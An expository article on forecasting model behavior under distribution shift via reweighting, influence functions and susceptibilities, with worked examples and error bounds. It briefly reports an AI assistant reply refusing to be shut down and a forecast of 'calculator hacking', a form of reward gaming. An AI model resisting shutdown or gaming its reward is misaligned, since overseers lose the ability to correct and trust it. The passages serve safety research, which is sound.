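# Predicting Out-of-Distribution Behavior from Small Reweightings of the Training Data

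## Reweighting, sensitivity and distribution shift

Before release, developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples from the same source as its training data. In use, the model also receives data from other sources, such as new users, another hospital or a later year. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift, and the model's behavior on the new data is its out-of-distribution behavior. One proposal for predicting that behavior is to slightly change how much each training example counts (a reweighting), measure how the model responds, and extrapolate to the larger change in deployment.

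Some distribution shift is almost certain. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that vocabulary, topics, syntax and meaning all drift over time in three popular collections of training text for language models, and that models do best on text written around the same time as their training text. Developers still have to predict before release how a model will act. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. Over three releases in the GPT-5 series, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per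 100,000 replies and measured at 35.2. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and less to changes in what users wrote. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

That method needs a sample of conversations close to the ones the new model will have. Often nobody has such a sample, and then the training data may be the only evidence available.

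### Weights and the density ratio

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right output $y_i$, and a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong each prediction is. The weighted training loss is

$$L(\theta; w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), sets every $w_i$ to 1 and searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Giving one example a weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as adding a second copy of it to the sum.

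The equal-weight average estimates the model's loss under the training distribution $p_{tr}$, which is the wrong quantity if deployment data follow some other distribution $p_{te}$. The correction uses the density ratio, $r(x,y) = p_{te}(x,y)/p_{tr}(x,y)$: how many times more common an example is in deployment than in training. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, go through the derivation, which is a cancellation. Weight each example by $r$ and average over the training distribution:

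$$\sum_{x,y} p_{tr}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{te}(x,y)}{p_{tr}(x,y)}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p_{te}(x,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

The right-hand side is the deployment loss. (For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.) So if $r$ exists everywhere, the deployment distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution with weights $r$.

The ratio exists only where $p_{tr}$ is above zero. A distribution's support is the set of examples it can produce, and the cancellation works whenever the training support covers the deployment support. This condition is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and overlap in importance sampling (*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, 2025).

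If deployment can produce an example that training cannot, the ratio's denominator is zero there. The weight "should be infinity", as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* puts it, but there is no training example to apply it to. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any model whose loss is always positive, the weighted loss is then strictly below the true deployment loss, because it omits the loss on the missing region. A model trained this way can still do well by luck. In the paper's toy task, the inputs fill a grid of four squares and the training data cover only the left two. The weighted classifier's boundary happened to be correct on the right side too in one version of the task, but the classifier failed completely in another.

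### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the right output for a given input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in demographics, though the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. If patients over 70 are twice as common at the second hospital, each patient over 70 in the first hospital's training data gets a weight of 2.

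Label shift is a change in how often each output occurs, with the distribution of inputs for each output staying the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. If the real rate is now 5%, each pneumonia case in the training set needs a weight of 50 and every other patient a weight of about 0.95. A patient with a cough is also more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than before it, so label shift can change the probability of an output given the same input and still be a reweighting.

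Subpopulation shift changes the mix of groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a mixture in which group $g$ has share $\alpha_g$, and the deployment distribution as the same groups with shares $\beta_g$. The weight for every member of the group is then $\beta_g/\alpha_g$. Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures for studying this problem, has 4,795 training images. The largest group holds 73% of them and the smallest has 56 images, or 1.2%. For a deployment in which that smallest group made up a quarter of the data, each of the 56 images would need a weight of about 21. (Distributionally robust optimization trains against the worst such mix.)

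Concept shift changes the correct output for a given input. *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the example of soft drinks in the United States, whose names vary by region. This shift is a reweighting if the training data contain the same picture under both names, since putting more weight on one name is enough to produce it. If the data all come from one region, the shift is not a reweighting, because the pair of picture and new name lies outside the support, even though the picture does not.

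The remaining case is inputs that training never produced, as when a classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then meets cartoons. The same textbook chapter reasonably calls this covariate shift, since a cartoon cat is still a cat, but no reweighting of photographs yields a cartoon. For groups, this is the case $\alpha_g = 0$ with $\beta_g > 0$, which Yang and colleagues consider both harder and more common in real data. The terminology is also less clear here, because the training distribution doesn't determine the right output for inputs it cannot produce. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out, the usual measures of concept shift therefore have no definite value on those inputs.

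Even when a distribution shift is a reweighting of the training data, the weights may be unknown. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) split the shifts that language models face into an observable and an unobservable part, and argue that established corrections address only the observable part. For example, reweighting conversations by topic will miss a change in what people want from conversations on a given topic.

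### Training sensitivity and evaluation sensitivity

"Sensitivity to reweighting" can refer to two easily confused quantities. Training sensitivity is how a model's behavior changes when developers retrain it on slightly reweighted data. Evaluation sensitivity is how a fixed model's average loss changes when the weights on the test data change.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and its correct output is always 0, while group B makes up the other 10% and its correct output is always 1. The model cannot distinguish the groups, so it outputs the same number $c$ for every input, and the loss is the squared error. If B has share $p$ of the training weight, training minimizes $(1-p)c^2 + p(1-c)^2$, which gives $c = p$. Ordinary training therefore gives $c = 0.1$, with a loss of 0.01 on A, 0.81 on B and 0.09 on average.

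If that model stays fixed and B's share of the test data rises to $q$, the average loss is $0.01 + 0.80q$, which is 0.114 at 13% and 0.81 at 100%. The average loss is linear in $q$, so it can be extrapolated exactly to any mix using only the loss on each group.

Retraining with B at 13% of the training weight raises $c$ to 0.13 and lowers the loss on B from 0.81 to 0.757. The slope of B's loss at the original weights is $-2(1-p) = -1.8$. A first-order estimate, which extends that slope in a straight line, predicts a loss of 0.756 at 13%, very close to the true value. At 100%, the same line predicts a loss of −0.81, which is impossible for a squared error, and the true loss is 0.

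Adding group B examples to the test data therefore raises the average loss, while adding them to the training data lowers the loss on B. Either sensitivity can be zero when the other is not. If the groups start with equal weight, the model learns $c = 0.5$ and has a loss of 0.25 on both. Changing the test mix then leaves the average loss the same, but retraining with different weights still changes the model. The reverse happens if the model can see which group an input belongs to and the correct outputs for B are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction for B is then 0.5 at any positive weight, so reweighting the training data does not change the model's predictions, but each extra B example in the test data still raises the average loss.

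A deployed model is fixed, so evaluation sensitivity is directly relevant when the mix of users changes, provided that testers have measured the loss on every group that matters. Training sensitivity describes how the model would have differed if its training data had been weighted differently. Using it to predict the existing model's behavior requires a further assumption, roughly that if a behavior changes a lot when the training examples are reweighted slightly, the data did not firmly determine that behavior, and it is less trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs. This may or may not be true. Training sensitivity does have the advantage of being defined for any output, including the output on an input outside the support of the training data. Reweighting photographs cannot produce a cartoon, but a developer can still ask how the model's answer on a cartoon would change if some of the photographs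 counted for more in training. For a single training example, the derivative of that answer with respect to the example's weight is an influence function.

### The size of a reweighting

Calling a reweighting small requires a measure of size. The two common ones both come from the density ratio:

$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{te}[\log r], \qquad D_{\chi^2} = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[(r-1)^2].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution and the chi-squared divergence both measure the size of a distribution shift. Both are zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a group grows from 10% to 13% of the data, while the proportions within the group and within the rest of the data stay the same. Examples in the group get a weight of 1.3 and all others get 0.967, so the KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is $0.13\log 1.3 + 0.87\log 0.967$,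 or about 0.005. If the group becomes all of the data, the KL divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, since a sample in which a few examples carry most of the weight acts like a smaller one. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that $N$ reweighted examples are equivalent to about $N/(1+D_{\chi^2})$ ordinary ones when $N$ is large.

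| Change in a group's share | KL | Chi-squared | What 1,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 13% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 990 |
| 0.1% to 5% (the pneumonia example) | 0.15 | 2.4 | about 290 |
| 10% to 100% | 2.3 | 9 | 100 |

The choice of measure matters in the middle row, where the January outbreak is a fairly modest change by KL divergence but a large one by chi-squared, because squaring magnifies the weight of 50 on a handful of patients. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue for KL because the sample size needed is about $\exp(D_{KL})$ when the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average, while a calculation from the variance can give a sample size far larger than the task requires. In the pneumonia example the logarithm does not stay close to its average, so the rule is less reliable there.

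Small shifts also compound across features. When the features of an input are independent and shift equally, Agapiou and colleagues show that the factor $1+D_{\chi^2}$ multiplies from one feature to the next. For 1,000 yes-or-no features that each go from 10% to 13%, it reaches $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so a million examples have an effective sample size of about 48. This shift is inside the support and tiny in every feature, but reweighting a finite training set can hardly reproduce it. The factor grows much more slowly when most features barely shift. When it does grow large, a few enormous ratios can make the trained predictor depend on a handful of data points, "or even one single datapoint", according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017). Kimura and Hino describe a common remedy, raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The results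 are steadier, but they no longer match the deployment distribution on average.

The move from 10% to 13% covers one thirtieth of the distance to 100%, so a forecast that extends the slope measured over that step to the whole distance multiplies the measured change by thirty. Whether such a forecast can be trusted depends on four disputed questions. The first is how large a reweighting a first-order estimate can handle before it becomes inaccurate. The second is whether a large neural network responds to the weights at all, since it may fit nearly all of its training examples whatever their weights. The third is how closely the shifts that deployed models encounter resemble reweightings of their training data. The fourth is whether a small change in the weights can tip training into a different solution, in which case the slope measured beforehand may have nothing to do with the resulting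 model.

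## Influence functions: the derivative of a trained model with respect to its data weights

A developer could measure the slope by training the model twice, with slightly different data weights, and comparing the results. An influence function gives the slope for every training example at once from a single trained model.

These derivatives can arguably be used to predict much about training on other datasets, because many changes to a dataset, like a distribution shift inside the support, are changes of weights. Dropping an example sets its weight to 0. The bootstrap, a standard way to measure statistical uncertainty, imitates a fresh sample by drawing from the existing one with replacement, which gives the examples random whole-number weights. Once the derivatives are known, a prediction for any of these datasets requires only a weighted sum. If the model depends smoothly on the data weights,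 halving a small reweighting cuts the prediction error to about a quarter.

### Origins in robust statistics

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in the 1970s in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, give his definition. Let $T(P)$ be anything computed from a distribution $P$, such as an average or a fitted parameter, and let $\delta_z$ be the distribution that always produces the point $z$. The influence of $z$ is

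$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, P) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T((1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon\,\delta_z) - T(P)}{\epsilon},$$

the rate at which $T$ changes as copies of $z$ replace a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. To predict a whole change of distribution, from $P$ to $\tilde P$, one adds up the influences:

$$T(\tilde P) \approx T(P) + \int \mathrm{IF}(z; T, P)\, d(\tilde P - P)(z).$$

The influences average to zero over $P$ itself, so the predicted change is simply the average influence of the examples in $\tilde P$.

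The point $z$ can be one that $P$ would never produce. For example, a labeled cartoon of a cat has a well-defined influence on a classifier trained only on photographs. The derivative therefore covers changes to the training data that reweighting can't make, provided that someone can supply labeled examples of the new kind.

A second line of work began with the jackknife, which refits a model with each data point left out in turn to see how much the result varies. In a 1972 Bell Labs memorandum, Jaeckel replaced the refits with derivatives and called the method the infinitesimal jackknife. According to *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018), statisticians have mostly used it to prove theorems about other estimators. From 1977, Cook and others used related calculations to find the data points a regression depended on, typically in very small datasets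 (one had 24 data points and 10 parameters). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Deriving the formula

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $i$, and $\hat\theta(w)$ for the parameters that minimize the weighted training loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

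$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(w)) = 0.$$

This holds for every choice of weights, so the left-hand side stays at zero as any one weight $w_j$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $w_j$ is zero too. The weight enters in two places, directly as the multiplier of $\nabla\ell_j$ and indirectly through $\hat\theta(w)$. Differentiating both gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta) + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_j} = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

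The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If $H$ has an inverse, then

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_j} = -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

This technique is called implicit differentiation because it works from an equation that defines $\hat\theta(w)$, without needing an explicit formula. The gradient is example $j$'s pull on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move in response. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. A single example can move the parameters a long way in a direction that those points barely constrain.

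Usually the interest is in some output $\phi(\theta)$ and not in the parameters themselves. It might be the loss on a test example, or the log-probability that a language model gives to a certain reply. By the chain rule, its derivative is

$$\psi_j = \frac{d\phi}{dw_j} = -\frac{1}{n}\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

For a whole reweighting, the first-order estimate adds the contributions of all the examples:

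$$\phi(\hat\theta(w)) \approx \phi(\hat\theta(1)) + \sum_{j=1}^n (w_j - 1)\,\psi_j.$$

If a distribution shift has known density ratios, these are the weights $w_j$ to insert.

Koh and Liang used the formula to trace the effects of a shift they had created. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Influence revealed the problem. For a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The fitted coefficients did not reveal it, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than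 the feature marking a patient as a child.

This diagnosed an error that was already known rather than forecasting one. Influence functions depend on the model not changing too much, so Koh and Liang left open how to handle more global effects, such as that of a whole subpopulation of a hospital's patients.

### A worked example

A model with one parameter shows what happens when the change is larger. Fit the line $y = \theta x$ by squared error to two groups. Every example in group A has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and every example in group B has $x = 2$ and $y = 0$. If B makes up a share $p$ of the data, the loss is $(1-p)(1-\theta)^2 + 4p\theta^2$, and the minimum is at

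$$\theta(p) = \frac{1-p}{1+3p}.$$

Suppose there are 90 examples of A and 10 of B, so $p = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.692$. The gradient of the loss is $-0.615$ for an A example and $5.538$ for a B example, and the Hessian is 2.6. By the formula, $\theta$ changes by $-0.0213$ per unit of weight added to one B example and by $+0.0024$ per unit added to one A example.

Raising B's share to 12% means giving each B example a weight of 1.2 and each A example a weight of 0.978. To first order, the extra weight on B changes $\theta$ by $-0.0426$ and the reduced weight on A changes it by $-0.0047$. The total is $-0.0473$, a slope of $-2.37$ per unit of $p$. This gives an estimate of $\theta = 0.645$, and the true value is 0.647. The same slope can be used to estimate the model's output on an input that neither group contains. At $x = 3$ the output is $3\theta$, which is 2.077 before the reweighting. After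 it, the estimate is 1.935 and the true output is 1.941.

The estimate becomes inaccurate for larger changes, as the table shows. The table's last two columns add the next terms of the Taylor series, which use second and third derivatives.

| B's share | True $\theta$ | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| 30% | 0.368 | 0.219 | 0.437 | 0.337 |
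| 50% | 0.200 | −0.254 | 0.619 | −0.187 |
| 90% | 0.027 | −1.201 | 2.294 | −4.159 |

At 50% the first-order estimate has the wrong sign, and at 90% each further term makes the estimate worse. The curvature of the loss is $2(1+3p)$, which falls to zero at $p = -1/3$, where $\theta(p)$ becomes infinite. A Taylor series converges only for changes smaller than the distance to the nearest such point. From $p = 0.1$ that distance is 0.433, so the series diverges for any share above about 53%. This limit applies to real datasets even though none can have a share of minus one third. Even within the limit, convergence can be too slow to be useful. At 50%, the series needs terms up to the 49th order to come within 0.01 of the true value.

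The error comes entirely from using the old curvature. At 50%, the gradient of the new loss at the old $\theta$ is 2.46 and the new curvature is 5, which gives a step of $-2.46/5 = -0.492$ and reaches the new optimum, 0.2, exactly. The first-order estimate divides by the old curvature, 2.6, and so nearly doubles the step. Giordano and colleagues mention a 2017 estimator by Beirami and colleagues that recomputes the inverse Hessian for each set of weights, but this requires considerable computation. If the loss is not quadratic, a single step with the new curvature would also miss the new optimum.

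### Conditions and error bounds

Giordano and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the first-order estimate and the result of refitting. The bound requires a smooth loss whose second derivatives change gradually near the solution. The Hessian must have an inverse no larger than a constant $C_{op}$ over the whole range of parameters considered, which rules out flat directions and ensures the starting solution is unique. The gradients, Hessians and weights may be large for individual examples, but their mean squares must be bounded.

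The size of the reweighting enters through a number $\delta$. It is the most that the new weights change either the average gradient or the average Hessian, at any parameter value in the range. If $\delta$ is small enough, then

$$\|\hat\theta_{IJ}(w) - \hat\theta(w)\| \le 2\,C_{op}^2\,C_{IJ}\,\delta^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_{IJ}$ is the first-order (infinitesimal jackknife) estimate. The constant $C_{IJ}$ is 1 for a quadratic loss. Otherwise it grows with the number of parameters and with how quickly the Hessian changes.

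In the worked example, $C_{op}$ is $1/2.6$. If $\theta$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, $\delta$ is eight times the change in B's share. When B's share is 12%, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.0076, and the actual error is 0.0021. The theorem stops applying at a share of about 26%, where the bound is 0.5, too large to be useful for a parameter between 0 and 1.

The theorem is most favorable when only a few examples change. If the number of examples removed is fixed, the error shrinks at least in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows, whichever examples they are. At the other extreme, Giordano and colleagues do not expect the estimate to work when all the weight is put on the example with the largest gradient. Most distribution shifts lie between these cases, but they resemble the second in that their effect on the average gradient does not shrink as the dataset grows. Doubling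 a group's share, for example, changes the average gradient by about the same amount in a dataset of a thousand examples or a billion, so more data does not make the first-order estimate of such a shift more accurate.

When the conditions hold, the approximation can be much faster than refitting. Giordano and colleagues used a model with about 39,000 parameters to group 1,000 mouse genes by their activity over time after an influenza infection, and they estimated how well it would predict omitted time points. Fitting the model once took 42 seconds and computing the Hessian took about 360 seconds, after which each estimate took almost no time. Refitting the model for every choice of omitted time points took up to about ten times as long. The approximation gave somewhat lower error estimates than refitting, but the gap was no larger than the gap between refitting and the true test error. They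 also found that some common optimizers stopped at points where the gradient was still fairly large. The method did not work well at those points because its derivation starts by setting the gradient to zero.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) bounds the higher-order terms of the series. The bound on the second-order term grows with the cube of $C_{op}$, so nearly flat directions make it especially large. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) uses such series under covariate shift without extrapolating to the shifted data. It builds prediction intervals from the errors of models that each omit one training example, and weights those errors by the density ratio. The derivatives approximate only the leave-one-out refits, which change the data weights very little, while the density ratios account for the shift. When the series replaces refitting, however, the coverage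 guarantee holds only in the limit of many examples or many terms.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian in large networks

Large neural networks violate the conditions in two ways. Their Hessians typically have no inverse, as Singh and colleagues note, because many changes to the parameters leave the training loss the same. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, where some directions may even curve downward. (Susceptibilities, which describe a distribution over models, do not need a unique minimum.)

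Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is computed by approximating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, which guarantees that no direction has negative curvature. Damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, makes the matrix invertible.

This changes what the derivative measures. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the modified formula approximates the effect of training with extra weight on one example and a penalty for any movement away from the current parameters and outputs. The result describes a small change to the existing model, and retraining from scratch may produce a different model. Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement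 of the network's internal representations.

The computation is also a problem, because the full matrix for 52 billion parameters would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. The first way to reduce the work is to compute the vector $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ once for each output of interest, then multiply it by each training example's gradient. Each product is that example's influence, up to a constant factor.

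One way to find the vector without forming the matrix is an iterative method called LiSSA, which Koh and Liang adopted. Starting from $r = v$, where $v = \nabla\phi$, it repeats the update

$$r \leftarrow v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\,r,$$

with a small constant $\alpha$ and an estimate $\tilde G$ made from a few random examples. When $r$ stops changing, apart from sampling noise, $\alpha r$ is the required vector. Each update costs at least as much as computing a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of them, and the whole process starts again for every new output.

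Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that takes less computation, called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between different layers, giving each layer its own, much smaller matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC assumes that the values entering the layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, which reduces the matrix to a Kronecker product of two matrices with a million entries each. A computer can easily invert these. Because the assumption is only roughly true, EK-FAC keeps the directions it gives but measures the average curvature along each one again. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each measurement. EK-FAC needs to fit the matrices only once per model, and analyzing each new output then takes little computation.

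Calculating the gradients for every example in the training corpus would take as much computation as training the model, so Grosse and colleagues searched a sample of at least 10 million text sequences for most of their experiments and shared each gradient among many queries. They also restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, on a much smaller language model, this restriction lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the time per influence calculation from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds.

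The results suggest that language models use their training data in ways that would be hard to guess from word overlap. In one reply that Grosse and colleagues studied, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences merely shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

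For the outputs examined in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. Yet no single sequence had much effect. In the eight cases plotted for the largest model, adding one more copy of any sequence would raise the log-probability of the reply by less than 1, which multiplies its probability by less than $e$ (about 2.7), and effects of even 0.1 in log-probability were rare. Predicting how a reweighting affects such a reply therefore requires adding up many small influences, not just finding a few decisive documents.

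Koh and Liang's influence-function predictions closely matched actual retraining when they removed single examples from a logistic regression's training data, but results for neural networks are mixed.

### Finding the few data points that decide a conclusion

We can also use the derivatives to search for the reweighting that does the most damage. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* whether dropping a small fraction of a study's data, say 1%, could overturn its conclusion. Refitting without each possible subset is impractical. A dataset of 400 points has about a billion subsets of four, so at one second per refit, trying them all would take more than 33 years.

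The first-order estimate makes the search easy because it treats the effects of different points as additive. Suppose a conclusion would be overturned if some quantity $\phi$ rose by $\Delta$, for instance because an effect would change sign. Broderick and colleagues compute $\psi_j$ for each data point and sort the points by this value, most negative first. Dropping a point changes its weight from 1 to 0, which changes $\phi$ by about $-\psi_j$. They remove points in order until the predicted rise reaches $\Delta$, then refit the model once without those points. If the refit overturns the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile, even if the approximation was inaccurate. If it doesn't, removing a different small set might still overturn the conclusion.

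In a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households, the estimated effect of access to credit on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that removing one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.40, and refitting without that household gave 0.4. Removing 15 households produced an estimated effect of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would count as a statistically significant benefit.

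The original Mexican estimate was not significant, but Broderick and colleagues found similar fragility in significant results. In an Oregon study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program, most of the health benefits were highly significant, yet for most outcomes, removing about 100 of some 22,000 people reversed the sign of the estimate. Other results were more robust. In a study of cash transfers to poor Mexican households, reversing the sign of the final period's effect required removing 6.6% of the data.

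Collecting more data does not remove this fragility. Let $\sigma$ be the root mean square of $n\psi_j$. The usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as the dataset grows. If the influences are normally distributed, dropping the 1% of points that most affect the estimate in one direction shifts it by about $0.027\,\sigma$ at any large sample size. This shift exceeds the margin of error above about 5,400 data points, and with a million points it is more than thirteen times as large. A result can therefore have almost no sampling error and still depend on a small part of the population that another place or year might lack.

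The approximation held up in nearly all of the refits but failed badly in one. A more elaborate model of seven microcredit trials included a parameter for how much the effect of credit on business losses varies between countries. According to the approximation, removing a selected 0.5% of the data would reduce the logarithm of this parameter from −2.3 to −4.1. Refitting the model without those data instead raised the logarithm to −0.15. A measure of variation cannot fall below zero, and linear approximations tend to fail near such limits, even after a change of scale, such as taking the logarithm, that removes the limit.

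The method also can't handle large removals, though this matters less for a robustness check than for a forecast. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the metric to gene-expression data, points out that if a conclusion holds until the linear approximation breaks down, its robustness is no longer a concern. Someone forecasting a shift cannot consider only small changes, because the deployment data determine how large the change is.

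## Susceptibilities: the sensitivity of a distribution over models

Grosse and colleagues used damping because the Hessian of a large network is not invertible. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Garrett Baker, George Wang, Chris Elliott and others, many of them at the AI safety research organization Timaeus, instead differentiate averages over a distribution of many parameter settings. Such an average can change smoothly with the data even when many settings fit equally well, and calculating its derivative does not involve inverting a matrix.

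They call this derivative a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that measures how strongly a material magnetizes in a weak magnetic field. The underlying mathematics is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Hessian may have no inverse.

### A cloud of models around the trained one

The distribution is a posterior, which gives a parameter setting more probability the lower its training loss:

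$$\rho(\theta) \propto e^{-n\beta L(\theta)}\,\pi(\theta).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the prior $\pi$ is the distribution over parameters before any data arrive. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the data affect the posterior. A large $n\beta$ concentrates the posterior on the parameters with the lowest loss.

This posterior covers every solution that the network could have learned, and sampling from all of it is computationally infeasible. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore study the neighborhood of one trained model, with parameters $\theta^*$, by using a normal distribution centered there as the prior:

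$$\rho(\theta) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the available data and $\gamma$ sets how tightly the distribution stays around $\theta^*$. Samples from this local posterior form a cloud of slightly different models. The cloud spreads widely in directions that barely affect the loss and is thin in directions where the loss rises steeply.

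An observable $\phi(\theta)$ is any number that depends on the parameters. It could be the log-probability of a certain reply, or the output of a classifier trained only on photographs when it is given a cartoon.

To change the data, one mixes the training distribution $p_{tr}$ with a probe distribution $p'$, such as computer code:

$$p_h = (1-h)\,p_{tr} + h\,p'.$$

At $h = 0.1$, code, the probe data, replaces a tenth of the original training data. Each model's average loss changes by $h\,\Delta L(\theta)$, where $\Delta L(\theta)$ is the model's loss on the probe data minus its loss on the original training data.

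### Why the response is a covariance

The new data multiply each model's posterior density by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(\theta)}$, which is about $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L(\theta)$ for small $h$. Models that do relatively well on the probe data therefore gain weight. The weights must still add up to 1, which turns the factor into $1 - n\beta h\,(\Delta L(\theta) - \langle\Delta L\rangle)$, where angle brackets denote an average over the original cloud. The average of the observable becomes

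$$\langle\phi\rangle_h \approx \langle\phi\rangle - n\beta h\,\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ across the cloud. The susceptibility is the derivative divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L].$$

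Physicists call this relation the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It lets us compute the response to a small change in the data from the distribution over models for the original data, without training on the new mixture.

For example, suppose $n\beta = 30$, the cloud consists of four models, and $\phi$ is the probability that a model refuses a certain request.

| Model | $\phi$ | $\Delta L$ | Relative weight at $h = 0.1$ |
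|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.01 | 1.03 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.02 | 1.06 |

The models that refuse more often also do better on the probe data. The covariance is −0.0025, so the average refusal probability should rise by $30 \times 0.0025 = 0.075$ per unit of $h$. At $h = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.4075, which matches exact reweighting of the four models. At $h = 1$, the estimate is 0.475 and exact reweighting gives 0.471. But in a real network, a large shift can favor parameters far from every sampled model, and reweighting the samples cannot reveal those parameters.

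### Relation to influence functions

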